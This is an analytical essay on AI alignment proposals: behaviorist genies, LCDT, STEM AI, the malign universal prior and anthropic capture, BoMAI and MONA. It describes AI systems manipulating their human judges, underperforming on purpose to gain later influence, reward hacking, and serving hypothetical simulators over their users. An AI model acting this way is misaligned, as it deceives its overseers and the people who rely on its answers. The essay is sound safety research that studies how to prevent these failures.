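Yudkowsky's version of the restriction appears in Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* ("genie" is another word for a task-directed AGI). The system may model material objects and technology in any detail, but it may model minds only in ways its designers have listed as permitted. These minds include the users, the programmers, other AIs and, to some extent, the system itself. The molecule designer could model in any detail how a compound binds to an enzyme. It might also have a permitted model in which chemists read reports and sometimes reject them, but none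 that predicts which wording would persuade a particular chemist.

One way to build such a system is to design a clean AI that detects when a modeling problem is becoming a problem about minds and switches to a permitted model. This is hard because human choices affect so much else. The price of a chemical depends partly on what buyers expect, so a system that forecasts the price well may be modeling the buyers. The design may also need a *nonperson predicate*, a test that certifies that a computation is not a person, so that the AI's predictions never contain a being that can suffer. The test would have to cover every hypothesis the AI might consider and have no loopholes, yet pass enough harmless computations for the AI to function. If the AI can rewrite itself, it would also have to keep these limits when it does.

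The other design gives up self-improvement. Its builders know every algorithm in the system and what kinds of model each can form, and they make the system poor at modeling people. Human monitors approve each new subject before the system may study it, so they could refuse to approve "strategies for manipulating programmers", or the study of distant superintelligences, which Yudkowsky also wanted to rule out. But the system might form a human model somewhere the monitors do not check, such as in another program it writes. The monitors would also struggle to keep up if the system proposed a new human-related subject every second. And the design does not fit a modern neural network, because developers do not know what algorithms it has learned.

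Yudkowsky calls the limit "a very severe restriction". It blocks several obvious ways for an AI to work out what its users want, even when they give it a limited order, and the system would still need most of the other safety properties of a genie. He nevertheless considers it one of the few restrictions that might make an AI safer to build without making it useless. A commenter on the entry doubted this, writing that it would be shocking if developers accepted such a loss of effectiveness for the sake of safety. The commenter added that an AI that becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people has something deeply wrong with it, which will probably cause trouble some other way.

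The second objection is a good reason not to rely on the restriction alone. It is weaker against using the restriction as a backup, because developers who may have missed a fault would want it to do as little damage as possible.

### Checking the work of a system that knows its judges

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, 2019) makes a broader case for caution. It describes engineers who want an AGI to design a city's mass transit system but are not completely sure the AGI is safe. They first run it on data from invented cities. The designs look sensible and come with arguments and statistics. Whether the engineers should trust the AGI depends partly on how much it knows about people like them. They can judge a design only by how it looks, with limited time and information. An AGI that knows what they approve of can produce designs that look better than they are.

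Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 1,000 designs are good, and that the engineers' inspection passes 90% of good designs and 5% of bad ones. Then 90 good designs and 45 bad ones pass, so a design that passes is good with probability 90/135, or 0.67. Now suppose that the AI's knowledge of its judges raises the pass rate of bad designs to 60%. Then 540 bad designs pass along with the 90 good ones, and the probability falls to 90/630, or 0.14. Without any inspection the probability is 0.10, so the inspection helps a lot in the first case but very little in the second.

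Leaving out human models reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. When engineers see a flawed design, they repair the system and try again, which tends to favor systems whose flaws they cannot see. If several rounds of repair doubled the pass rate of bad designs from 5% to 10%, only half of the designs that passed would be good. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure toward hidden flaws to be weaker than the pressure inside an AI that models its judges, because it acts less often.

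The example so far ignores the benefits of knowing about people. A transit designer that understands how people travel will probably produce more good designs. But if bad designs pass 60% of the time, the share of good designs would have to rise from 10% to about 57% for a design that passes to be as likely to be good as before. The example also assumes that something pushes the AI to use what it knows about its judges, as training on human approval would.

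### When something else goes wrong

Kumar and Garrabrant also expect the first AGI to differ from its intended design, because its builders will make mistakes. An AI that knows a lot about people could then do more harm than one that knows little. In their toy example, a programming slip reverses the sign of the AI's objective. An AI meant to solve puzzles would then avoid solving them, but an AI meant to satisfy human preferences would work to frustrate them.

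A good model of human psychology would help a faulty AI to manipulate people, hide what it was doing or break into secure systems, because it could predict what mistakes people would make and which loopholes they would miss. An extortionist could also pressure an AI that cares about human values by threatening to hurt people unless it cooperated. That threat would not work on an AI that designs molecules and has no concept of human welfare, though the extortionist could still threaten the people who run it.

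Two further dangers arise only if the AI's model of a person is very detailed. The first is what Bostrom calls "mind crime", the mistreatment of simulated beings that matter morally. An AI that predicts a frightened person accurately enough might create something that feels fear. The second is that the model could become an agent inside the AI. People make plans, so an AI might predict them by searching for good plans, and that search could end up pursuing aims of its own. Kumar and Garrabrant think that human models make this second danger only slightly more likely.

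Kumar and Garrabrant also give reasons why avoiding human models would be difficult. Transit systems are for people, so even a description of a task involving one contains information about people. An abstract puzzle carries traces of whoever designed it. Someone would also have to specify each task exactly, and exact specifications usually leave out things people care about. Kumar and Garrabrant think developers should decide early whether a system will model people, because it should do so either very well or not at all. They suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated world is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video.

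### Where Garrabrant and Shah disagree

Shah accepted much of this reasoning but rejected the conclusion. His main objection was that designers need a lot of information to pick out the behavior they want from the enormous number an AI could show. Each yes-or-no fact about what people want halves the possibilities, so 20 such facts select one behavior out of about a million. A general preference for plans with small side effects narrows the possibilities only as much as a few such facts. He concluded that the most useful AI will be the one that takes in the most facts about what people want. Such an AI will understand people well even if nobody gave it an explicit human model, and lacking that understanding would limit its performance.

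Shah thought developers could accept that ceiling only if the whole world coordinated or if one group got far ahead of everyone else. In the second case, the group would need its AI's help to gain control of events, but the AI could not predict how society would react to any action. People would have to devise the plan themselves and use the AI for narrow purposes such as inventing a new technology. Shah thought this would be particularly difficult, though he said he had no strong argument beyond intuition.

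By the time Shah and Garrabrant discussed human models in February 2021, Garrabrant had a new main reason for avoiding them. He thought that, with enough work, people examining an AI's internal activity might learn to distinguish thoughts about physics from thoughts about humans, but he saw no hope of distinguishing honest thoughts about humans from manipulative ones. He therefore thought a rule against all thinking about people would be easier to enforce than a rule against manipulation. Shah agreed that oversight is harder when a legitimate task is close to manipulation, but he was much more optimistic about oversight in general.

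Shah initially argued that how much a system learns about people depends mostly on its task, and much less on the source of its training feedback. A system trained to do physics would learn little about humans even if humans trained it. Garrabrant answered that many safety methods have people judge an AI's reasoning as well as its results. In *iterated amplification*, for example, people break a problem into parts, AI helpers work on the parts, and a new AI learns to reproduce what the people and helpers do together. An experiment can test a physics prediction without revealing anything about the physicist. But if there is no standard for good reasoning that is independent of humans, an AI whose reasoning people judge will learn a good deal about its judges.

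Shah said that he had not appreciated this point before. Using numbers he admitted were invented, he guessed that feedback on reasoning might multiply what a physics system learns about humans by ten, but add only about 1% for a system that does sales. This creates a problem for task-limited AI. Technical tasks offer the best chance of building an AI that knows little about people, but supervising its reasoning on those tasks would also increase that knowledge the most, proportionally. Developers might have to choose between an AI that doesn't know about the people judging it and an AI whose reasoning they have corrected.

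Their other disagreement was about whether an AI can learn to reason in general without learning from people. Shah would bet against it, because the AI would have to go through something like evolution to discover good reasoning, and copying people is much easier. Garrabrant thought designers could build in some ideas about how an ideal reasoner should make decisions, which would teach the AI little about how humans actually make them. But he accepted that an AI that had found its own ways of reasoning might be hard to understand. Both approaches are risky, because overseers may miss manipulation by an AI that learns from people, and may not understand at all how an AI reasons if it learns on its own.

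Neither Shah nor Garrabrant expected the route without human models to succeed. Shah thought the plan based on human feedback was more than a hundred times as likely to work. Garrabrant was not confident that either route was safer, and wanted researchers to study both because none of the options satisfied him. Better tools for inspecting an AI's reasoning would narrow this disagreement, but would also weaken Garrabrant's main reason for leaving out human models.

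### Science without people

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, described a concrete version of the restricted approach in 2020, called "STEM AI". Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use tools that reveal the model's internal representations to make sure that these don't cover anything outside those problems. Such an AI would be much less able to trick people than one with detailed models of human behavior, and it might still be very useful in areas such as protein research.

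Hubinger pointed out that a model that reasons only about its permitted problems could still create another model that reasons about other things. He suggested preventing the AI from searching internally for good plans, or ensuring that every such search is myopic. STEM AI also could not help to align other AIs with human wishes, because its safety depends on never reasoning about humans. Hubinger therefore worried that it might give the world powerful new technology, and make advanced AI easier to build, without making that AI any safer.

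When Garrabrant wondered whether an AI could do superhuman scientific work without modeling people, Shah gave the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. AlphaFold shows that a system can be extremely good at a valuable scientific task without predicting what anyone thinks. This supports the idea that an AI could design molecules without a model of humans, because the task is similar. But people chose AlphaFold's problem, collected its training data and decided what to do with its predictions, so its success doesn't show whether a system could choose research questions, design experiments and move between fields without learning from people how to do so.

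Some uses might need only narrow abilities. Byrnes objected during the discussion that an AI that cannot interact with people seems uncompetitive and unable to solve alignment, though he found Garrabrant's suggestion of using it to develop brain-scanning technology helpful. Shah thought the approach would be safer than the alternative for a system somewhat smarter than people, but more frightening for one vastly smarter. Such a system might seek more resources, study the outside world to get them, and quickly learn enough about people to turn on them. So the restriction best suits a system with a bounded task and modest abilities.

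### Keeping the model but ignoring the influence

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes removing an AI's reason to influence other agents without limiting what it knows about them. Under ordinary *causal decision theory* (CDT), an agent picks the action whose effects it expects to be best. LCDT, or "Lonely CDT", does the same after removing some of those effects from its calculation. It cuts the last link in every causal path from its present choice to a choice made by any agent, including its own later self.

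Take a molecule designer that sends a report to a chemist, who then decides whether to make the compound:

choice of design → report → chemist's decision → compound made

LCDT cuts the link from the report to the chemist's decision. The system still predicts that its choice will change the report and that the chemist's decision will determine whether anyone makes the compound. But it acts as if nothing in the report could change that decision.

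The system fills the gap with a fixed guess about its own behavior. Suppose it expects to recommend compound A 70% of the time and compound B 30% of the time, and that the chemist would approve A 90% of the time and B 20% of the time. The system puts the chance of approval at 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, whichever compound it recommends. Because this estimate stays the same whatever it does, it can gain nothing by flattering or misleading the chemist. The cuts apply only when it chooses an action, so at other times it can learn accurately how chemists respond to reports.

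The post uses a problem called *iterated imitation* to show how this removes a motive for deception. In each round, an agent and a human each pick one of two actions. In every round but the last, the agent knows what the human will do and gets 1 point for matching. A match in the last round is worth far more. If the agent never matched the human in the earlier rounds, the human copies its final action, so a match is certain. Otherwise the human picks at random.

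Suppose there are ten rounds and a match in the last is worth 100 points. An agent that always tries to match gets 9 points from the early rounds and has a 50% chance of the 100, for an expected total of 59. An agent that fails nine times on purpose gets 100. With a final prize of V points, deliberate failure is better when V > 9 + V/2, or V > 18. A CDT agent will therefore play badly for nine rounds to gain influence over the human in the tenth.

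An LCDT agent ignores that influence. In each early round it compares 1 point for matching with 0 for not matching, so it matches. Its expected score is 59 points instead of 100, and anyone watching can see what it is capable of.

LCDT does not give an agent good aims. In the training-or-deployment problem described earlier, an LCDT agent always defects because it assumes that its behavior cannot affect the overseer. The overseer therefore catches it the first time it defects in training. LCDT's supporters hope that developers could then correct the agent until it behaved well, knowing that it was not faking its good behavior.

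However, an LCDT agent can't cooperate with people in some ordinary ways. It would never ask a person to open a door, because it assumes asking makes no difference. Koen Holtman, who works on similar designs, pointed out in a comment that if a person hands out the agent's rewards, the agent regards every action as equally good and may as well act at random. Holtman thought LCDT could work well when a sensor or a program gives the reward and the people nearby are only bystanders, because the agent would then have little reason to manipulate them.

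LCDT also needs something to mark which parts of the world model are agents, because it cuts only the links that lead to agents. If the system represents a person as a large collection of cells and chemical reactions, with no single part labeled as an agent, it cuts no links to that person and can still deceive them. The post suggests that language models may learn the concept of an agent on their own, since so much text depends on it, but it gives no method for making sure they do.

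Even with correct labels, the agent can affect people in ways the cuts do not cover. For example, it might swap the wiring of two buttons before a person presses one, which changes what the person's choice does without changing the choice. In another example from the discussion, an agent considering whether to burn someone's kite could end up almost certain that the kite no longer exists yet fairly confident that the owner is still flying it. Hubinger accepted this incoherence because it appears only when the agent chooses an action and need not distort what it learns. But an agent that ignores the effects of its actions on people will ignore many of the ways it can harm them.

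LCDT's supporters mainly want to use it for imitation. The agent would predict what a careful person would do, perhaps one who could consult many copies of themselves, and then do the same. It could succeed at this without influencing anyone. But if that person would deceive the user, the agent might too. It is also unclear how the agent would build the accurate model of the person that it needs, because it assumes that its present choices can't affect its later ones.

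### Whether a language model has a part for other minds

The behaviorist genie and LCDT both require someone to find where a system represents other minds. Developers might then remove, monitor or label that part. Current language models do have such representations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the leading models match people on many tests of theory of mind. But small changes to a test's format can lower their scores, and a model that correctly states what someone believes does not always act accordingly.

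In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied how several openly available models separate a person's beliefs from the facts. They used short texts, such as one in which Anna believes a cup is blue but it is really red. They then copied small pieces of a model's internal activity from one example into another and observed how its answers changed. One piece, which they call a slot, holds the color. Another, which they call a router, determines whether the model answers with Anna's belief or with the facts.

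Changing the slot altered the models' answers about reality nearly as much as their answers about belief, so deleting it would damage their grasp of plain facts. The router seems a better target, because the researchers could use it to switch a model between belief and reality without introducing a new color. But they also report, from a companion study, that models use the same arrangement for fiction, other times and "what if" questions. A scientific AI needs to handle "what if" questions, so removing the machinery for beliefs might make it worse at science.

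The experiments were also very simple. They tested statements about colors, not predictions of what Anna would do. In a related test, a model has to infer a character's belief from what the character saw. Models with 3 billion parameters were unreliable at this, while those with 7 billion did well. So a small enough model might lack the ability without anyone having to remove it, though it would also be worse at many other things.

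Experiments that disable the parts of a model involved in theory of mind have also impaired other abilities. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) compared models' internal activity on stories that require theory of mind with their activity on similar stories that do not. In 20 models, they switched off the units whose activity differed most, at most 1% of the total. The models got worse at theory of mind, at pragmatic reasoning (working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words), and at keeping track of objects as they are moved around in a story. Their scores on two basic language tests did not clearly fall.

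The damage was not very specific, since performance fell nearly as much when Tsvilodub and colleagues instead switched off an equal number of the least relevant units. Choosing the right units accounted for only about a quarter of the measured effect on theory of mind. The researchers call their evidence for a shared mechanism suggestive, and it is even weaker evidence that anyone could remove theory of mind without harming other abilities. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) also found that disturbing a very small set of parameters linked to theory of mind harmed general language understanding. In some models, the disturbance interfered with how they encode word positions.

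These studies all used models that had learned from ordinary human text. A system trained only on chemical structures might never develop these mechanisms, in which case its developers would have nothing to remove. How much a system loses by lacking them depends on how people give it instructions. If chemists fill in a form with the target enzyme and the acceptable toxicity, a system that reads only the form needs little pragmatic reasoning. If they want to make vague requests in plain English, some part of the system has to work out what they mean.

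## Reasoning about simulations and distant minds

An AI that can both locate itself in the world and model other minds faces a danger that neither ability creates alone. It may suspect that its data comes from a simulation whose builders reward particular answers. If it thinks this likely enough, it may give those answers, and people in the real world would then act on them. Researchers call this *anthropic capture*. ("Anthropic" here refers to reasoning from the fact of one's own existence, not to the company.) This can happen without any contact from simulators, and even if none exist, because the AI acts on its own guesses about what they would want.

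### An attack that needs no contact

In *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* (2016), Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence far from Earth that wants to influence what happens here. It simulates many copies of an AI on Earth and gives them the same inputs as the original. The Earth AI cannot tell by introspection whether it is one of the copies. If copies greatly outnumber the original, the most probable explanation of its inputs is that it is a copy. Because the superintelligence decides what is true inside its simulations, it then controls what the Earth AI believes about its surroundings.

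The possibility of being in a simulation matters most for an AI whose goals refer to things outside it. Suppose an AI's goal is to do whatever its programmers really want, and it identifies the programmers as whoever causes the keystrokes it receives. Once it believes that a simulator causes them, it will try to do what the simulator wants instead.

A superintelligence that never communicates with Earth can have this influence only if the Earth AI predicts what it would do. Yudkowsky assumes that the superintelligence uses a *logical decision theory*, meaning that it chooses as if its choice also settled what accurate predictors expect of it. It then benefits from running the copies, because an AI that models it well will expect them. Running them takes few resources compared with the value of controlling everything a civilization might later build. The superintelligence would do even better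 if the AI expected copies that it never ran. But in the discussion under Arbital's version of the entry, Yudkowsky argued that an AI good enough to detect this deception would give the superintelligence a reason to run them.

By Yudkowsky's account, the attack works by default if three things are true:

- The AI reasons about what causes its inputs.
- It believes that distant superintelligences probably use logical decision theories and care about what happens in this part of the universe.
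- A change in its beliefs about its surroundings can redirect its goals.

### Counting the copies

Suppose a molecule designer believes that 999 simulated copies and one real one are considering the same request, and gives each equal weight. It can recommend the best compound or one that it thinks the simulators prefer. Compared with the honest recommendation, the simulators' compound gains 1 in each simulation and costs 10 in reality. Its expected value is

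0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 10 = 0.989

so the system recommends it. The loss in reality would have to exceed 999 before honesty paid, and every extra copy raises that figure.

Ignoring very improbable hypotheses does not help, because the simulation hypothesis is the more probable one. A rule that discards anything below 1% would discard the hypothesis that the system is in the real world, which has a probability of 0.1%. Yudkowsky's list of principles sets a much lower floor, 0.0001%, but a million simulations would put the real-world hypothesis below that too. The list also limits how good or bad any outcome can seem to the system, which could make things worse. If a disaster in reality can count for no more than 1, a gain of 0.01 in each of 999 simulations outweighs it (0.00999 against 0.001).

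The payoffs are easier to dispute than the arithmetic. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, points out that a decision in reality may affect a large part of the universe, while a decision in a simulation that takes little compute affects only what the simulators put in it. If the loss in reality were a million instead of 10, the expected value would be about −999 and the system would answer honestly.

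This correction doesn't help an oracle that only reports probabilities. In Matolcsi's example, people ask an oracle whether their president will look back with approval on a war against an alien civilization, or on giving in to its demands. Ordinary evidence favors war. But the oracle reasons that such a moment happens once in reality and perhaps millions of times in simulations that contain only the oracle and its inputs. It also guesses that more of the possible simulators hold the aliens' values than hold human values. It therefore expects to observe approval if it recommends surrender, and honestly reports this.

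The people who asked would have good reason to disagree. A farmer who loses their planet to the aliens can object that nobody would bother to simulate a farmer in detail just to fool an oracle. The oracle can reply that the farmer probably doesn't exist. The AI and the people who rely on it can reasonably draw very different conclusions from the same evidence about the outside world.

### A prior over programs

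Nobody can count the simulations of an AI, so the weights must come from another source. In the 2016 post *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, Christiano took them from Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that searches every computable way of predicting the data. A *prior* is the set of weights a reasoner gives to hypotheses before seeing any evidence. In Solomonoff induction, each hypothesis is a computer program, and each extra bit of length halves its weight, so a program 10 bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times the weight. The method drops programs whose output conflicts with the data and predicts by a weighted vote of the rest. A program's running time does not affect its weight.

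Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, illustrates the problem with the example of predicting what a person will type. A program could simulate the person's immediate surroundings, the Earth, or the universe from its beginning, and then pick out what the person types. Simulating the whole universe may take the least code, because its starting conditions may be simpler than Earth's. But a program could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate this one. If that universe has simple enough laws, this indirect program may be the shortest. Xu compares this to a programming language so clumsy that the shortest way to write almost anything in it is to call a second language. Doing so bypasses any safety features of the first language.

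The inhabitants of the other universe could exploit this. They discover that their laws of physics are simple, and infer that programs containing their universe get a lot of weight from anyone who uses this prior. They look for civilizations that use it to make important decisions. Then they arrange some easily read part of their own world so that it reproduces the data one of those civilizations has seen. Their predictions are accurate until there is a decision they want to influence, and then they change the output.

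Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then betrays its user need not be longer than one that just predicts well, because nobody has to write the betrayal into it. The program contains only the laws and starting conditions of a universe, and the beings who evolve there think of the plan themselves.

Xu also makes rough guesses about program length. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule, might fit in about 16 bytes, including a starting pattern and an instruction for reading the output. Xu puts a universe with intelligent life at 10 to 1,000 bytes. Specifying that someone is using this version of the prior for an important decision might take a million bytes. The programs that fit the data could therefore easily include a simple universe of schemers. The schemers can also ignore most worlds. If they care about only one world in a million to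 one in a billion, and one decision in a thousand, they can concentrate their influence by a factor of a billion to a trillion. This has the same effect as making their program 30 to 40 bits shorter.

Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing Xu's post, argued that Solomonoff induction is not essential to the argument. An AI would be vulnerable if it preferred simple explanations, could estimate what kinds of civilization exist and what they want, and used hypotheses that directly describe its own inputs. A theory of physics does not specify which thing in the world is the AI, so such a hypothesis needs extra length to pick out one sensor in one place. The simulation hypothesis needs less extra length, because simulators would deliberately target the AI's point of view. The first-person belief that a self-unaware system lacks is therefore central to Kosoy's version of the argument.

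This point partly persuaded Cole Wyeth, a sceptic who had assumed that such a principled method would give simulations only the weight they deserve (*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, 2025). But Solomonoff induction has no built-in assumption that a computer inside the world is running it, so the fact that its data come from a robot rather than the inside of a star counts as unlikely and needs explaining. Wyeth compares this to a bad argument for God, that being a thinking creature rather than a rock is so unlikely that a thinking creator must have arranged it. Wyeth still guesses that the prior is not malign "in practice".

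### Whether a practical system would believe it

The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, thinks the usual form of that argument fails because no computer can run Solomonoff induction. Simulators live in computable universes, so they can study only civilizations that use a practical substitute. Such a substitute has to favor programs that finish quickly, and a program that runs a whole universe before making its first prediction is extremely slow. Simulators therefore could not influence the methods people actually use, although they could influence Solomonoff induction itself.

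A commenter replied that manipulators don't need to simulate everything they manipulate. One of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals officials trust, and use them, without simulating the government. Xu adds, citing Hubinger, that a fast program may contain slower ones, so a preference for speed is not a complete defense. These replies show that the attack may still be possible when computing power is limited, but not that it would succeed. nostalgebraist is still right to ask how simulators could understand a practical method well enough to steer it.

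Simulators also have trouble knowing which part of their world the program prints, since they can't observe which part it is. Christiano accepts that they would never get feedback. But they could put their message in many places at once, and he thinks programs that happen to record one particular camera on Earth are even rarer than programs that print the simulators' message.

Xu doubts another hope, that simulators with different aims would cancel each other out, because weight falls so steeply with length that one simple universe might dominate any given decision. Even 100 equally influential universes could each try to influence a decision with 1% probability and otherwise not interfere with the others.

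In the Arbital discussion, Christiano himself raised what may be the most practical objection. An AI that is 99.999% sure it is in a simulation could make tens of thousands of mistakes, but he regards this as a failure of learning, because a good learner should notice the problem after about a hundred failed predictions of interference. Suppose that, in the molecule example, half the remaining simulations would be revealed as simulations at each request. After seven requests with no such sign, the odds that the AI is in a simulation fall from 999 to 1 to about 8 to 1, and pleasing the simulators is no longer worthwhile.

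Yudkowsky replied that the belief might not be an error. If a superintelligence really runs a million copies, a safeguard that removes only false beliefs will leave this one in place. Simulators could also interfere only after the one decision they care about, so the AI would learn nothing from earlier requests. Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, adds that the simulators could end each simulation after interfering and start another from the uneventful present, so that the simulations' share of the weight never falls. Christiano's answer is therefore fairly strong for a system that handles thousands of similar chemistry requests, but weak for one that advises on a single major decision.

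Even a very intelligent reasoner might decline to act on such speculation. A commenter on Xu's post found it hard to imagine being more than 95% sure of any argument of this kind, and was confident that none would lead to stabbing a family member. Kosoy answered that people accept strange-looking acts, such as surgery, when they believe the theory behind them. A theory of simulators that explained the exact values of physical constants might be equally convincing. Nobody has such a theory, so the commenter's doubt seems reasonable for now, but it is based on today's evidence and may not hold for a much better reasoner.

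### Ways to block it

The simplest remedy is to keep the AI from thinking about simulators. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* recommends this for any system short of a Sovereign, since no known limited task requires thinking about alien minds. This restriction would also prevent two related dangers. An AI that models a hostile superintelligence in detail might lose control of the modeled mind. Or it might conclude that it must adopt the goal of making paperclips, and hide the change from its programmers, to stop an AI with that goal from doing something terrible. Yudkowsky's list would go further and rule out accurate models of any mind (behaviorism).

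Christiano thought it was futile to try to stop a sophisticated AI from considering something that humans can imagine. He found the danger of a simulated hostile mind "really unconcerning" and worried that raising it made safety researchers look crazy. Yudkowsky agreed that this danger should not be high on the list of things to explain to newcomers. But a task-limited system might have great computing power that its goals keep it from using, and he worried about a smaller, hostile mind inside it without that restraint.

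Domaining, which confines reasoning to the subjects a task needs, is easier to apply to a narrow system. A molecule designer that can form hypotheses only about chemistry cannot express "a simulator wants compound B". A general text predictor lacks this protection, and its operators can make the problem worse by asking about unlikely events. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives the example of a lucky result from a random number generator, which a model might take as a sign that someone staged it. The counterfactual oracle relies on rare random erasures to avoid self-fulfilling predictions, and this could make capture more likely.

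Developers could instead make the AI care only about its local task. In the copy-counting example, if results inside simulations count for nothing, pleasing the simulators has an expected value of −0.01. However, "local" is hard to define. If it means "whatever the people typing the requests want", an AI that believes simulators are typing will still serve them. A fixed formula is safer. If the AI scores each structure using only its atomic coordinates, the score is the same in every possible world, so no belief about simulators can change it. This would protect a molecule designer well, although the formula would have to capture everything the chemists care about.

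An AI could use a decision theory that resists threats. If simulators run copies only because the AI gives in, predictably refusing removes their reason to run them. This is a good answer to blackmail, provided that the blackmailers predict the AI correctly. A commenter on Wyeth's post proposed it as an answer to malign priors too. Others objected that an agent needs beliefs about its situation before it can apply any decision theory, and that a malign hypothesis looks to the agent like any other belief about the world. Matolcsi's oracle makes a prediction from corrupted beliefs without ever agreeing to a threat, so a policy of refusing threats would not change that prediction.

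## Planning over long horizons

Myopia is meant to stop an AI from biding its time, but people call a system "long-horizon" for three different reasons:

- It cares about distant outcomes, so that results far in the future affect what it chooses now.
- It can predict distant outcomes and work out how to bring them about.
- It runs for a long time without anyone checking on it.

Predicting the distant future, running for a long time and caring about distant outcomes are separate properties. A climate model projects temperatures a century ahead but has no preference about them. A thermostat runs unattended for years but responds only to the current temperature. Someone saving for retirement cares about an outcome decades away that they can barely predict.

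Predicting and planning far ahead is an ability in the strict sense, but caring about distant outcomes and running for a long time are not. Myopia limits what a system cares about, so a myopic molecule designer might know exactly how a ten-year drug trial works and give that knowledge no weight when it picks a structure. (LCDT, by contrast, ignores influence on other agents, however soon it takes effect.) The training methods below also limit what a system cares about. Dividing a job among separate instances of a system limits both what each instance cares about and how long it runs. One proposal for regulation targets capable planners with long-term goals, and the other targets long unsupervised operation.

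### Discounting the future

In reinforcement learning, developers usually set how far ahead an agent looks with a *discount factor*, γ (gamma), a number from 0 to just under 1. A reward t steps in the future counts for γᵗ of its face value. A reward of 1 at every step forever is therefore worth

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1/(1 − γ)

This total is the agent's *effective horizon*, roughly the number of steps that matter to it. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0 it is one step, so the agent considers only its immediate reward.

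Suppose an act reduces reward by 1 now and adds 100 after 50 steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the later reward is worth 100 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5, so the agent rejects the act. At γ = 0.99 it is worth 100 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60, so the agent accepts. A developer can prevent such long-term plans by lowering γ, but the agent then also rejects useful ones, such as a slow experiment that would improve all its later designs.

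A large enough reward outweighs discounting. At γ = 0.9, an agent would give up an immediate reward of 1 for a reward of 200 after 50 steps (200 × 0.9⁵⁰ is about 1.03), and it might value permanent control of its own rewards far more than that. A ceiling on rewards limits this effect. If the reward at each step is at most 1, all rewards from step 50 onward are together worth at most 0.9⁵⁰/(1 − 0.9), or about 0.05. A time cutoff is stricter still, because the agent gives no weight to rewards that come after it.

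### The boxed myopic agent

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, combined a cutoff with a locked room. They started from the worry that a sufficiently capable reinforcement learner would take control of whatever supplies its reward, and of any people who might interfere. Their design, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), is meant to make this pointless. It works in episodes:

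1. An operator enters a sealed room with the computer and starts an episode, and the door locks.
2. The agent prints text on a screen. The operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1.
3. When the operator presses the button to leave, the computer ends the episode and records a reward of 0 for every remaining step.
4. The door opens. Only now can anything the agent wrote affect the outside world.

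The agent chooses its words to maximize reward in the current episode alone. By the time those words can affect anything outside the room, it has already received all of that reward, so it gains nothing from power outside. Cohen and his co-authors think this argument would hold even for an omniscient agent that saw exactly how to take over. But the argument does depend on confining the agent to the room, since an equally short-sighted agent with an internet connection might manage to seize its reward channel within an episode.

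The agent learns partly from a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes. The mentor takes over more often when the agent expects to learn more this way, and the chance of a mentor-led episode falls toward zero over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, assuming its enormous set of hypotheses includes true descriptions of the world and of the mentor's behavior. This assumption makes the design impossible to run, because the agent would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives.

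One loophole is that the agent may not know whether its reward is the number the operator types or the number stored in a certain memory cell of the computer. If nobody has ever tampered with that cell, both hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. Under the second, it could gain by tricking the operator into starting a process outside the room that later rewrites the cell. Cohen and colleagues therefore favor hypotheses that need little memory during an episode. A hypothesis that uses ℓ memory cells starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1, each extra cell divides the weight by ten. A hypothesis in which only the room affects current rewards should need less memory than one in which outside events also matter, because it doesn't have to keep track of those events until the door opens.

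The second assumption is that every sufficiently accurate hypothesis of the dangerous kind uses more memory than the true one. Under this assumption, Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability that the agent eventually settles on harmless hypotheses permanently approaches 1 as β approaches 0. As evidence for the assumption, they report that memory use rose with the size of the environment among the better programs on a public leaderboard of reinforcement-learning tasks. Those tasks are much narrower than the assumption, which covers hypotheses about the entire world.

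The proof also covers only the long run. For the period before that, there is an informal argument that, well before the agent knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there, it would learn that opening the door ends its reward. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) restates the result with the same gap. The design does not make the agent's answers correct, either. An operator in the room has to score a molecule before anyone has made it, so the agent earns reward for structures that look convincing. Cohen and colleagues think people could fix this fault by trial and error, because the agent has no ambitions outside. But a bad answer that an operator believes can still do damage outside, even if the agent has no ambitions there.

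### Approving one step at a time

Much useful work takes many steps, and an action can affect rewards that come much later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method for such work. The method targets *reward hacking*, in which a system gets high reward in a way its designers would not want. The paper focuses on hacks that take several steps, where an early action that looks harmless sets up high reward later.

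MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The two methods score an action differently:

ordinary reinforcement learning: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

MONA: r₁ + a₁

Here r₁ is the immediate reward, r₂ and r₃ are later rewards, and a₁ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing the action's results. Any foresight the system learns therefore comes from the overseer, and training does not reinforce the early steps of a scheme whose purpose the overseer cannot see. The system still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the current step.

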